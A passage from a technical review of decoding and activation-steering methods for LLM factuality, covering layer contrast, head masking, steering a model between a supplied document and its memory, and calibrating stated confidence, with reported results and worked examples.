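| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
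| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA-7B clearly improved on both tests, and it belongs to the model family on which Chuang and colleagues had developed DoLa. Another table in the same paper shows a small gain for Qwen 2 7B on TruthfulQA, but the baseline score matches one of the DoLa scores to four decimal places, so the match is probably a copying error.

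Even LLaMA-7B's improvement on TruthfulQA depended on removing the plausibility limit. With the original limit of one tenth, it scored 25.5% with DoLa and 25.7% without. An operator could hardly remove the limit when generating text, because DoLa would then select unlikely tokens with large ratios.

The length bias does not affect free-text generation, where the software compares single tokens. Da Silva and colleagues could not repeat the free-text version of TruthfulQA because OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-3 models used as judges. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had reported a version of that test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DoLa lowered the joint score from 44.6% to about 43.5%, and accuracy on TriviaQA stayed within 0.1 points of the unchanged model's 56.6%. DoLa's original gains may be real for the first LLaMA models, but there is little reason to expect them in later ones.

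### Why the contrast can fail

Da Silva and colleagues think the assumption about layers is wrong for many models. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions through the layers. Both stayed low until late in the network and began to rise at the same layer, so comparing with an early layer gives little information about which answer is right.

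In the running example, if the early layer gave both "Sydney" and "Canberra" a probability of 0.001, their probabilities would have grown 450-fold and 400-fold, and "Sydney" would still rank first. If the early layer gave "Canberra" 0.0005 instead, its probability would have grown 800-fold, and "Canberra" would rank first. The outcome then depends on tiny differences in a layer where the model has not yet computed an answer.

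This explanation is incomplete, because the researchers report the same pattern for LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the two models that DoLa helped on TruthfulQA. They also looked for a cause in how the models were trained and designed. In OLMo's published training checkpoints, the late rise was already present after 100 billion tokens and changed little afterward. Differences in the number of layers, vocabulary size and type of attention showed no clear relation to the results. The researchers did not have the resources to train models that differed in only one respect.

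The study also tested two activation methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt, such as pairs of countries and capitals, with a vector. The function vector method averages the output of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, then adds the result to the residual stream for a new prompt without examples. The task vector method takes the whole activation at one layer of a prompt with examples and uses it to replace the matching activation in the new prompt.

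Da Silva and colleagues counted how often each method reached at least 90% of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples in the prompt. Function vectors did so in 20% of model-task combinations with default settings, and in 52% after a search for the best settings. Task vectors did so in 35%. These figures probably overstate the methods' performance, because they use the best layer for each combination.

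On the country-capital task, a function vector built from 2 of GPT-J's 448 heads worked almost as well as one built from any larger set. In Mistral 7B, function vectors had no effect until they included 128 heads, and they kept improving up to 512, half of the total. A method that always selects the same small number of heads, as ITI usually does, could therefore suit one model but miss most of the relevant heads in another.

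### Using every layer

DoLa depends on choosing the right early layer. Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, found that DoLa performed worse on Llama 2 7B when choosing from all 32 layers than from only the first half. This suggests that the layer with the largest divergence is not always the best one. Their method, self logits evolution decoding (SLED), instead compares the final layer with all the earlier ones and combines the results.

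SLED treats the change in logits after an early layer as if it were a step of training. If the correct next token were $i$, training would move the logits in the direction opposite to $q_n - e_i$, where $q_n$ is the early layer's prediction and $e_i$ puts all the probability on token $i$. The software checks how well each candidate fits the actual change:

$$c_i^{(n)} = \max\Bigl(\cos\bigl(\ell^{(n)} - \ell^{(N)},\; q_n - e_i\bigr),\,0\Bigr)^2$$

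where $\ell^{(n)}$ and $\ell^{(N)}$ are the early and final logits. It adds the values for each candidate over all early layers and scales them to sum to 1, which gives an estimate $m_i$ of how likely each token is to be correct. At a sampling temperature of 1, it then adjusts the final logits by

$$\tilde\ell_i = \ell_i - \alpha\,(p_i - m_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the final layer's probability and $\alpha$ sets the strength. To limit the work, SLED does this only for the tokens with the highest final logits and rules out the rest.

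In the Australian example, if we use the logarithms of the two layers' probabilities as logits and consider only the two cities, the early logits minus the final ones are −0.12 for "Sydney" and −1.39 for "Canberra". The cosine is 0.88 if "Canberra" is the correct token and negative if "Sydney" is, so $m$ is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". With $\alpha = 1$, the logit of "Canberra" rises by 0.60 and that of "Sydney" falls by 0.45, which puts "Canberra" ahead by 0.93. No token's logit can move by more than $\alpha$. This makes SLED more cautious than DoLa, whose scores don't reflect how much more probable one admissible token is than another in the final layer.

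Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, describe SLED as a weighted average of the layers' predictions, but its formula uses how the logits change after each early layer. In the example, the early layer favors "Sydney" four to one, yet SLED counts that layer as evidence for "Canberra" because the logits later move toward "Canberra". SLED therefore shares DoLa's main assumption that growth in the later layers indicates the correct token. As evidence for this, Zhang and colleagues checked thousands of tokens and found that the change in logits usually had a positive cosine with the direction of training toward the correct token. This shows that later layers usually predict better than earlier ones, but not that the change distinguishes the true answer from a popular mistake whose logit rises at the same time.

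The reported gains are large but hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report improvements of up to 20% over existing decoding methods. Rashtchian and Juan, who both helped develop SLED, report improvements of up to 16% on two datasets, with decoding taking about 4% longer than with DoLa. Their tests included newer models such as Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. The 20% and 16% figures are the best results among many comparisons, so the typical gain is probably smaller. Rashtchian and Juan also write that they pick among multiple-choice options "by using the evolved logits". If they summed these logits without applying a softmax, the scores could have the same length bias as DoLa's, so a replication should check this first.

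SLED still needs tuning as well. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation (2025)* updated SLED's code for newer models with help from the original team, and chose the strength and the number of candidate tokens separately for each model. The paper's own method addresses a weakness in DoLa, which applies the contrast at every token, even when no fact is involved. Huang describes the remedy as a learned policy that switches the contrast on selectively, which requires a round of reinforcement learning beforehand. One of the paper's test questions was whether the comedian Josh Blue could compete in the Paralympics. Both the unchanged model and SLED correctly stated that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities, but concluded that he could not take part because they failed to recall or use the fact that he has a disability.

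Other methods extrapolate the trend across layers past the final layer. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, object that layer comparisons often treat the final layer as the most reliable, and they extrapolate the probabilities of critical tokens beyond it. He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, apply linear regression to the logits across layers. If the logit of "Canberra" rose by 1.0 per layer to reach 11.5 at the final layer, while that of "Sydney" rose by 0.1 per layer to reach 12.0, extending both trends by one layer would put "Canberra" ahead by 12.5 to 12.1. He, Takase and colleagues report gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. Extrapolation would do little for models in which the scores of right and wrong answers rise together.

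Huang's review includes nine works from 2025 and four from 2026 that act on token scores. *TRACE (2026)* uses evidence from several layers to correct the model's trajectory, and *Look Before You Leap (2026)* bases factual decoding on internal attribution signals.

### Contrasting with masked attention heads

Gema and colleagues made the less informed prediction in another way. Their method, DeCoRe, runs the model a second time with its retrieval heads switched off. These are attention heads that copy relevant information from earlier in the text, and researchers identify them by hiding a fact in a long document and recording which heads copy it. The software multiplies the outputs of these heads by zero and scores each token by

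$$(1 + \alpha)\log p_{\text{base}} - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}$$

Unlike DoLa, this score adds the contrast to the unchanged model's own log-probability. In the main version, $\alpha$ is the entropy of the unchanged model's prediction, so the contrast is strong only when the model is uncertain. Suppose the unchanged model gives "Sydney" 0.45, "Canberra" 0.40 and one other token the remaining 0.15, so the entropy is about 1.0. If the masked model gives "Sydney" 0.60 and "Canberra" 0.15, their scores are −1.09 and 0.06, and "Canberra" is chosen. If the unchanged model instead gave 99% probability to one of two tokens, $\alpha$ would be only 0.06.

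Comparing a model with a masked copy of itself requires a second forward pass for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. The software also has to store a second set of keys and values, because masking a head changes the activations in later layers. Using a smaller model in place of the masked one takes less computation, but when an 8-billion-parameter model served as the contrast for a 70-billion-parameter one, the share of prompts on which the larger model followed all instructions fell from 77% to 61%.

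DeCoRe barely changed how well the models recalled facts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its main version moved accuracy from 56.6% to 56.4% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 26.9% on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. The changes on the 70-billion-parameter model were no larger. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is marginal and suggest that retrieval heads may not be central to factual recall. In the same tests, ITI raised the 8-billion-parameter model's joint score on TruthfulQA from 44.6% to 66.1% but lowered its TriviaQA accuracy to 48.4%. This is further evidence that resisting popular falsehoods and recalling names are separate abilities.

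On free-text TruthfulQA, DeCoRe raised the smaller model's joint score from 44.6% to 53.0% and lowered the larger one's from 66.5% to 49.1%. Neither result is very trustworthy, because the judge must have counted many refusals as informative. It rated 78% of the larger model's answers without DeCoRe as informative, although the model reportedly answered "I have no comment" to 53% of the questions.

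DeCoRe's clear gains came when the answer was in the prompt. On a test that replaces the answer in a supporting document with a different name, the smaller model followed the document on 66.1% of questions with DeCoRe, up from 60.6%, and the larger one on 79.8%, up from 76.1%. Masking heads that copy from the text mostly removes information the text supplies, so contrasting the masked model with the original mostly strengthens that information. The method is therefore much more useful to a user who pastes in a passage about Canberra than to one who asks for the capital without a document.

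## Making the model rely on a supplied document

A model may write "Sydney" even when the user has pasted in an encyclopedia entry that names Canberra as Australia's capital. The task is to make the model rely on the entry instead of what it learned in training. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict.

Most experiments use false passages, such as "The capital of France is Rome", because a model that answers "Rome" almost certainly took that answer from the passage. These tests measure faithfulness to the passage, so a higher score means the model gave more false answers.

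### Heads that copy and heads that recall

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues looked for retrieval heads by hiding a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asking a question that only this sentence answered. They counted a head as copying a token if, as the model wrote that token, the head's largest attention weight fell on the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Only about 3–6% of heads averaged more than 0.1, the cut-off for a retrieval head. Chat models mostly used the same retrieval heads as the base models they came from. Gema and colleagues later masked retrieval heads in DeCoRe, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) has since identified them in Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and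 Olmo-3, with a lower cut-off for the last two.

When Wu and colleagues switched off the top 50 retrieval heads, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50%. Switching off random heads lowered scores much less. In Mistral-7B, switching off retrieval heads also lowered the F1 score on questions about supplied news articles by up to 23.1%, but hardly affected performance on questions the model answered directly from memory.

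Retrieval heads explain how text gets from a document into an answer, but not why a model would ignore the document. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J false statements about capitals and blocked attention from the last token to one part of the prompt at a time. When GPT-2 XL had answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, and blocking attention to the country's name in the passage made it less likely. They concluded that the later layers contain context heads, which copy the capital from the passage, and memory heads, which recall the one learned in training. The two groups add conflicting information at the last token.

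Attention heads may not divide cleanly into those that draw on the document and those that draw on the model's memory. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found heads that contribute to both, so switching one off can weaken the wanted answer along with the unwanted one.

A model's choice of source also depends on how the passage presents its claim. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, compared prompts such as "The grass is definitely purple" with prompts that called the same claim an unverified rumor. They averaged the residual stream at the end of the prompt for each version and took the difference as a direction $s$ for authority, scaled to length 1. They then gave each rumor prompt the value that its confident twin had along this direction:

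$$h'_{\text{rumor}} = h_{\text{rumor}} + (z_{\text{confident}} - z_{\text{rumor}})\,s, \qquad z = s \cdot h$$

Exchanging only these values in the activation, both ways and at eight layers, reproduced 68% of the wording's effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Doing the same along random directions reproduced almost none of it. The exchanged values came from ordinary prompts, so this is better evidence than most steering experiments provide that the unedited model uses the information when it chooses a source.

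### Switching heads off

Jin and colleagues turned their finding into a method called PH3. For each head, they replace its output with its output from a prompt that hides the capital, hold the other heads fixed, and measure how much the balance between the two answers shifts. To make the model favor the passage, they set the heads that favor the remembered answer to zero. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, this raised the share of answers that matched the false passage from 50.3% to 88.8% on average. Setting the heads that favor the passage to zero instead raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Heads found with questions about capitals also worked for questions about official languages and continents, although the gains varied between models.

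The gains mostly disappeared in a more realistic test. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of changing how models use documents, and tested PH3 on six models with passages from Wikipedia. When the passage contained the right answer, which is when a user would most want the method to help, PH3 changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +3.2 points. The prompts for these questions already included instructions and examples, which may have left less for PH3 to correct.

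JuICE, the method in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, rescales heads instead of removing them. It runs the model once to save the outputs of selected heads, then runs it again and uses scaled copies of those outputs to adjust the computation. The second run makes generation take more compute, whereas PH3 adds none once the heads have been found.

### Raising attention to marked text

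If the user or the software can mark the relevant passage, the model's attention can be directed to it without identifying which heads draw on memory. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, which multiplies the attention weights on marked tokens by a factor $\alpha$ at selected heads, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If a head gives 10% of its attention to the sentence about Canberra, setting $\alpha = 10$ raises that sentence's weight to 1.0 against 0.9 for everything else, or 53% after rescaling. Across four tasks, PASTA improved LLaMA-7B's accuracy by an average of 22% over few-shot prompting.

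PASTA edits attention weights after the model has computed them, which prevents it from using FlashAttention, a standard technique that saves memory by never storing the full table of weights. SEKA, a successor by Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoids this by editing the keys that heads use to look up tokens. In its simplest form, it changes the key of a marked token to

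$$k' = k + gPk$$

where $P$ picks out directions that separate relevant text from irrelevant text, and $g$ sets the strength. The researchers learned these directions from the same passages paired with relevant and irrelevant questions. On prompts of about 4,400 tokens, SEKA increased the time per answer from 0.55 to 0.58 seconds, while PASTA increased it to 1.58 seconds and nearly doubled peak memory.

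In one test, the prompt gave an old fact and a new one that replaced it. Gemma3-12B favored the new fact in 45% of cases with no emphasis, 49% with asterisks around the marked text, 68% with PASTA and 99% with SEKA. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 39%, 56%, 93% and 99%. When random directions replaced SEKA's learned ones, the figure was only 63% for Gemma3-12B but 96% for Qwen3-8B. The learned directions therefore added little in Qwen3-8B, where most of the gain came from enlarging the keys of the marked tokens. Selective Prompt Anchoring, a 2025 method that emphasizes marked text by adjusting token scores, did better than PASTA on the Gemma models but worse on Qwen3-8B.

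Lookback Lens, published in 2024, measures each head's attention to the document relative to its attention to the text the model has already written. It uses these measurements to score possible continuations and keeps the one that appears to rely most on the document. It can only choose among continuations the model proposes, so it cannot produce "Canberra" if every candidate contains "Sydney". High attention to the document also doesn't guarantee that the model has used the right sentence from it. Hagström and colleagues classify Lookback Lens as a decoding method but do not include it in their comparison.

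### Steering the residual stream toward a source

A third group of methods edits the heads' combined output rather than individual heads. SpARE edits this combined state using sparse autoencoder features linked to answering from the document or from memory, so that the model favors one source.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, use one direction for the whole choice. They collected questions that a model answered correctly on its own, even when reworded, but answered wrongly after reading a false passage. They took the average activation at the last token of the prompt, with and without the passage, and chose the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. At that layer, they compute

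$$v = \bar h_{\text{question only}} - \bar h_{\text{with passage}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ steers the model toward its memory, and a negative one steers it toward the passage. The comparison with SpARE uses NQ-Swap, a dataset in which the right answer in each passage has been replaced with a different one. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched only the chosen source.

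| Model | Passage, unchanged | SpARE | Lou and colleagues | Memory, unchanged | SpARE | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4 | 52.7 | 55.5 | 33.7 | 58.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 46.5 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.6 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 32.8 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 42.2 | 55.4 | 59.0 |

Neither method is best in every case. PH3 and JuICE increased use of the passage by 2 to 15 points in the same comparison, so the older results of nearly 90% don't hold for newer models and longer passages.

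Lou and colleagues claim more broadly that this direction works across tasks. They applied it, without refitting, to questions with retrieved documents, long conversations and written instructions. Llama's score rose from 62% to 82% on RGB, a test that rewards agreement with deliberately false documents. It rose only from 23.7% to 25.8% on CRAG, where the retrieved passages may be long, outdated or only partly relevant, and the other models gained 1 to 3 points there. Transfer was uneven even among simple factual conflicts. A direction learned on NQ-Swap raised agreement with the passage from 30.0% to 53.3% on one dataset but only from 60.0% to 60.7% on another.

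Shih and colleagues' experiments also give reason to doubt that one direction works for every task. Exchanging values along an authority direction learned from questions about materials closed 57% of the gap between confident and doubtful prompts on those questions, while a direction learned from questions about colors closed only 9%. The two studies are compatible, because Lou and colleagues can add a vector of any strength, while Shih and colleagues exchange only values that occur naturally. Adding a strong vector can affect many tasks even if the model normally uses different directions for them. For code generation, *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that the success of steering depended heavily on the task and on which source the researchers wanted the model to use.

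### Alternatives that need no internal finding

Context-aware decoding uses the same formula as DeCoRe, but it gets the less informed prediction by removing the document instead of masking heads. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" 0.60 and "Canberra" 0.30 without the encyclopedia entry, and 0.50 and 0.45 with it. Ordinary decoding still picks "Sydney". With $\alpha = 1$, "Sydney" scores $2\log 0.50 - \log 0.60 = -0.88$ and "Canberra" scores −0.39, so the method picks "Canberra". Like DeCoRe, it needs a second prediction for every token, but it doesn't need a search for heads.

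Jin and colleagues compared it with PH3 and with a prompt that told the model to use the passage. The table shows the percentage of answers about capitals that matched the false passage. A language model produced the long passages by expanding the one-sentence statements into documents.

| Model and passage | Unchanged | Prompt | Context-aware decoding | PH3 | PH3 and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
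| GPT-2 XL, short | 40.8 | 87.5 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 95.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, long | 52.8 | 75.2 | 63.6 | 91.3 | 94.4 |
| GPT-J, short | 62.5 | 64.5 | 89.9 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-J, long | 56.9 | 76.4 | 68.2 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B, short | 53.7 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B, long | 4.0 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 85.3 |

PH3 beat context-aware decoding in every row, but by only 2 to 3 points on LLaMA2-7B, the newest of these models. The prompt helped in some cases and not in others. Models have since become better at following instructions, and Hagström and colleagues found prompting much more reliable. Using the best of 12 prompts for each model, they raised GPT-4.1's agreement with false one-sentence passages from 25.7% to 95.6%.

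Adding more evidence to the prompt can also have a larger effect than steering. Lou and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B one, two, four or eight contexts for the same question. Without steering, agreement with the contexts rose from 49.4% with one context to 73.5% with eight. Steering added 6.1 points with one context but only 1.3 with eight. However, a longer prompt takes more compute to process, and repetition is weak evidence that a claim is true because, as Huang points out, several retrieved copies may derive from one article.

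The position of the relevant passage matters mainly in long prompts, where models often miss information in the middle. Moving the passage to the beginning or end can help if the software knows which passage is relevant. Li, Niu and colleagues instead left it in place and raised attention to the middle of a prompt with 30 passages. This made models better at finding answers there, whereas raising attention to all 30 passages sometimes slightly worsened the problem. PASTA mostly lowered accuracy. The answer's position made little difference in the shorter passages that Hagström and colleagues used.

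### When the document is wrong or silent

None of these methods checks whether the document is right. If the document named Sydney as Australia's capital and the model would otherwise answer Canberra, context-aware decoding could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Steering can also override a warning in the text. When prompts presented a false claim as doubtful, adding Shih and colleagues' authority direction to Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 14% to 76%.

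Huang therefore recommends testing each method with passages that are correct, passages that are misleading, and passages that omit the answer. Hagström and colleagues ran this test on 11 models, though not every method suited every model. Their main score counts agreement with a false passage as a success, but they also report accuracy. These are the percentages of right answers from Pythia-6.9B on simple facts that it had memorized:

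| Method | Correct passage | Wrong passage | Silent passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100.0 | 37.2 | 91.4 |
| Best of 12 prompts | 100.0 | 0.5 | 86.1 |
| PH3, toward the passage | 98.3 | 2.5 | 62.1 |
| PH3, toward memory | 91.4 | 86.0 | 90.4 |

When PH3 was set to favor the passage, agreement with wrong passages rose from 56.5% to 89.7%, and accuracy on the same questions fell from 37.2% to 2.5%. Passages that didn't contain the answer also caused errors, because the model took irrelevant names from them. This effect was stronger in Qwen2.5-7B, which kept its original answer 79.0% of the time when given an irrelevant passage without PH3, but only 16.7% of the time with it. The best prompt produced slightly more agreement with false passages than PH3 did, but the model kept its original answer 81.3% of the time when the passage was irrelevant.

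These facts favor memory, because Hagström and colleagues chose ones that Pythia-6.9B already knew. On real search questions, the same model got only 29.6% right with a silent passage, so it had less to lose. PH3 changed its accuracy by +3.2 points with correct passages, −1.4 with wrong ones and +0.4 with silent ones. An operator can weight such changes by how often each kind of passage occurs:

$$\text{gain} = r\,\Delta_{\text{correct}} + w\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + s\,\Delta_{\text{silent}}$$

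If 80% of passages are correct, 5% wrong and 15% irrelevant, PH3 would gain about 2.6 points on the search questions and lose about 7.5 on the memorized facts. More than half of that loss would come from the irrelevant passages. However, for 14% of the supposedly irrelevant passages in the search questions, at least five of nine models switched to the right answer after reading the passage, which suggests that some of these passages contained the answer.

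Across all the models, Hagström and colleagues found no method that handled every kind of passage well. Methods that increased the use of relevant passages tended to make models easier to distract, while methods that protected against distraction made models more likely to ignore a passage that contradicted their memory. Lou and colleagues did not run the full test, but they did steer Llama toward prompts that contained no conflicting passage. Its accuracy on questions it had always answered correctly fell from 100% to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset.

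It may be safer to have the model report the disagreement, so the user can check whether the entry or the model's memory is wrong. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tested steering models toward flagging a conflict or refusing to answer, using 40 examples of each. The steering partly worked, with smaller gains in models that already did this when prompted.

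## Matching stated confidence to internal confidence, and declining to answer

A model that can't produce the right answer can still warn the user that its answer may be wrong. Models often fail to do this even when their internal states or repeated samples point to an error. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning across repeated samples, with the doubt that an answer's wording expresses. They define that doubt as one minus the probability a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer, so "Hmm, maybe Canberra" expresses more doubt than "Canberra". On TriviaQA, many of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers had high semantic entropy but expressed little doubt.

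### Steering the wording

To find a direction for expressed doubt, Ji and colleagues had a larger model score how doubtful each answer sounded. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of the question, once over the questions with the most doubtful answers and once over those with the least doubtful, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the resulting direction $r$ during generation made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on two other question sets.

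Adding the same amount everywhere would make every answer sound doubtful. Their method therefore sets the strength $\alpha$ separately for each question $x$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(x)\,r, \qquad \alpha(x) = \text{clip}\bigl(su(x) - vu(x),\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

Here $su$ is the semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $vu$ is the doubt expressed in the wording. If $su$ is 0.8 and $vu$ is 0.1, the strength is 0.7, unless the maximum is lower. If the model answers "Sydney" in every sample, $su$ is 0 and the method does nothing.

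The table shows the results as percentages of all questions, averaged over three question sets. The third column shows wrong answers that still sounded confident after steering. Before steering, nearly all wrong answers sounded confident.

| Model | Wrong | Wrong and confident, after | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 25.7 | 22.3 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 35.4 | 29.1 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
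| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 43.1 | 34.6 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 27.0 | 23.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

The method reduced confident errors by about 30% on average in relative terms, but it didn't make any model more accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points. About two thirds of that drop came from answering fewer questions, and the remaining 3.4 points came from wrong answers that now expressed doubt. In Qwen2.5-7B, most of the drop came from added doubt. The extra refusals were fairly well chosen. Llama declined 8.8 more questions per 100 and lost 2.1 right answers, while declining the same number at random would have lost about 5.

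Ji and colleagues measured how often semantic entropy and expressed doubt disagreed, with one high and the other low. For Llama-3.1-8B, such disagreements fell from 35.8% to 28.3% of questions. The researchers did not report calibration error, because their method produces wording instead of numbers.

The control with random vectors shows that the direction matters more on some datasets than on others. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, random vectors of the same strength lowered Llama's confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the doubt direction lowered them to 26.2%. On TriviaQA, random vectors lowered them from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the doubt direction lowered them only slightly further, to 19.0%. About three quarters of the TriviaQA gain may therefore come from disturbing the model on questions where it was already unsure.

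The method also adds doubt to some correct answers. Samples can differ in incidental details even when they agree on the main fact, which raises semantic entropy and can lead the model to decline a question it would have answered correctly. Using probes instead of repeated sampling would be faster, but it makes this problem worse. On PopQA, the average doubt in Llama's correct answers was 0.17 without steering, 0.20 with sampled entropy and 0.39 with probes. Confident errors were also more common with probes, at 29.7% compared with 21.6%.

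### Steering a numerical rating

Some applications have the model state its confidence as a percentage. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied these ratings in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answered a question correctly and another to predict the rating it gave. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80 when they grouped questions by accuracy. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. They conclude that the model has usable information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states a rating.

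The separation is probably less complete than this figure suggests. As Marks and Tegmark's example showed, the direction that best predicts a property can differ from the one along which activations change. When Miao and Ungar compared differences between averages instead of probe weights, the similarity reached +0.26.

Researchers built a steering vector from prompts that led the same model to state high or low confidence about the same questions. On TriviaQA, steering moved Llama's average stated confidence from 48% down to 18% or up to 88%, depending on the vector's sign. Qwen's moved only between 46% and 68%. A vector built from mathematics problems also shifted stated confidence on general-knowledge questions.

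These averages depend heavily on the setup. The unsteered Llama's average rating on TriviaQA is 48% in one table and 24% in another, although the choice of vector should make no difference at a strength of zero. Precise control can also be difficult. Applying the base model's vector to the chat version of Llama gave an average rating of 86% at a strength of −0.25 and 39% at −0.50, so an operator who wanted 60% would have to find a narrow range between those two strengths.

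Miao and Ungar improve calibration by having the model answer a question and rate its confidence in separate runs. In the first run, the model answers and a probe estimates its accuracy. In the second, the model only gives a rating, which the software steers toward the probe's estimate. They report a 4- to 7-fold improvement in calibration, and lower calibration error than SteerConf, which combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts. The second run is necessary because steering the rating while the model was also solving the problem made its answers less accurate. In that joint setting, the directions for confidence and accuracy opposed each other, with a similarity of −0.63.

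A simpler alternative is to show the probe's estimate without steering the model. If the probe estimates a 60% chance that "Canberra" is right, the software can print "60%" next to the answer. Steering is worthwhile only if the model has to express that confidence in its own text, for example when it explains a recommendation.

Larger models built for step-by-step reasoning also have a direction for stated confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered three 32-billion-parameter models that rated proposed answers from 0 to 9. Pushing down along a confidence vector shifted the average rating by more than 2 points at almost every initial level of confidence, while a separate vector for commitment shifted it by less than 1 point. Pushing up could raise the rating only slightly when it was already near 9, so an average over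 all answers understates the effect. Lowering every rating by the same amount may reduce the calibration error, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

It also matters whether the signal reflects confidence in the answer or only the way the model words a rating. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined activations at a token before the request for a rating, so they can't contain information about that request. It also checked that the answers contained no words such as "maybe", which could have produced the same directions. Miao and Ungar cite a study by Kumaran and colleagues that found verbal confidence stored near the answer and retrieved later, which suggests that the model doesn't generate the rating only when asked.

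### Neurons that flatten the prediction

A model's token probabilities reflect its confidence even when its text doesn't state it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces part of this confidence to "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward layer. These neurons have large output weights but barely affect the logits directly, because they write along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Their effect comes from the normalization step before that matrix, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. When an entropy neuron makes the residual stream larger, normalization shrinks the other components.

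Suppose this halves all the logits. The lead of "Sydney" over "Canberra" shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, and the probability of "Sydney" falls from 62% to 56%. "Sydney" still ranks first, so a system that always picks the most probable token writes the same answer with less confidence.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models from GPT-2 to LLaMA2 7B. They tested GPT-2 Small on repeated text, which the model can continue confidently. Preventing one neuron from rising above its average activation lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but reduced the error when the model was confidently wrong.

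They also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move toward the token frequencies in its training data. This shift lowers confidence but can favor the wrong answer. "Sydney" is probably more common in that data than "Canberra", so the shift could increase the lead of "Sydney".

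These experiments measured entropy and prediction loss. They didn't measure calibration error on questions, error rates or refusals, so they explain a mechanism but don't show that an operator should edit it. Dividing the logits by a constant temperature flattens predictions in much the same way and doesn't require finding any neurons. Editing entropy neurons would have to work better than a temperature fitted on held-out answers. It might, because the neurons, unlike a fixed temperature, respond to context.

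### Recognizing a name and declining by default

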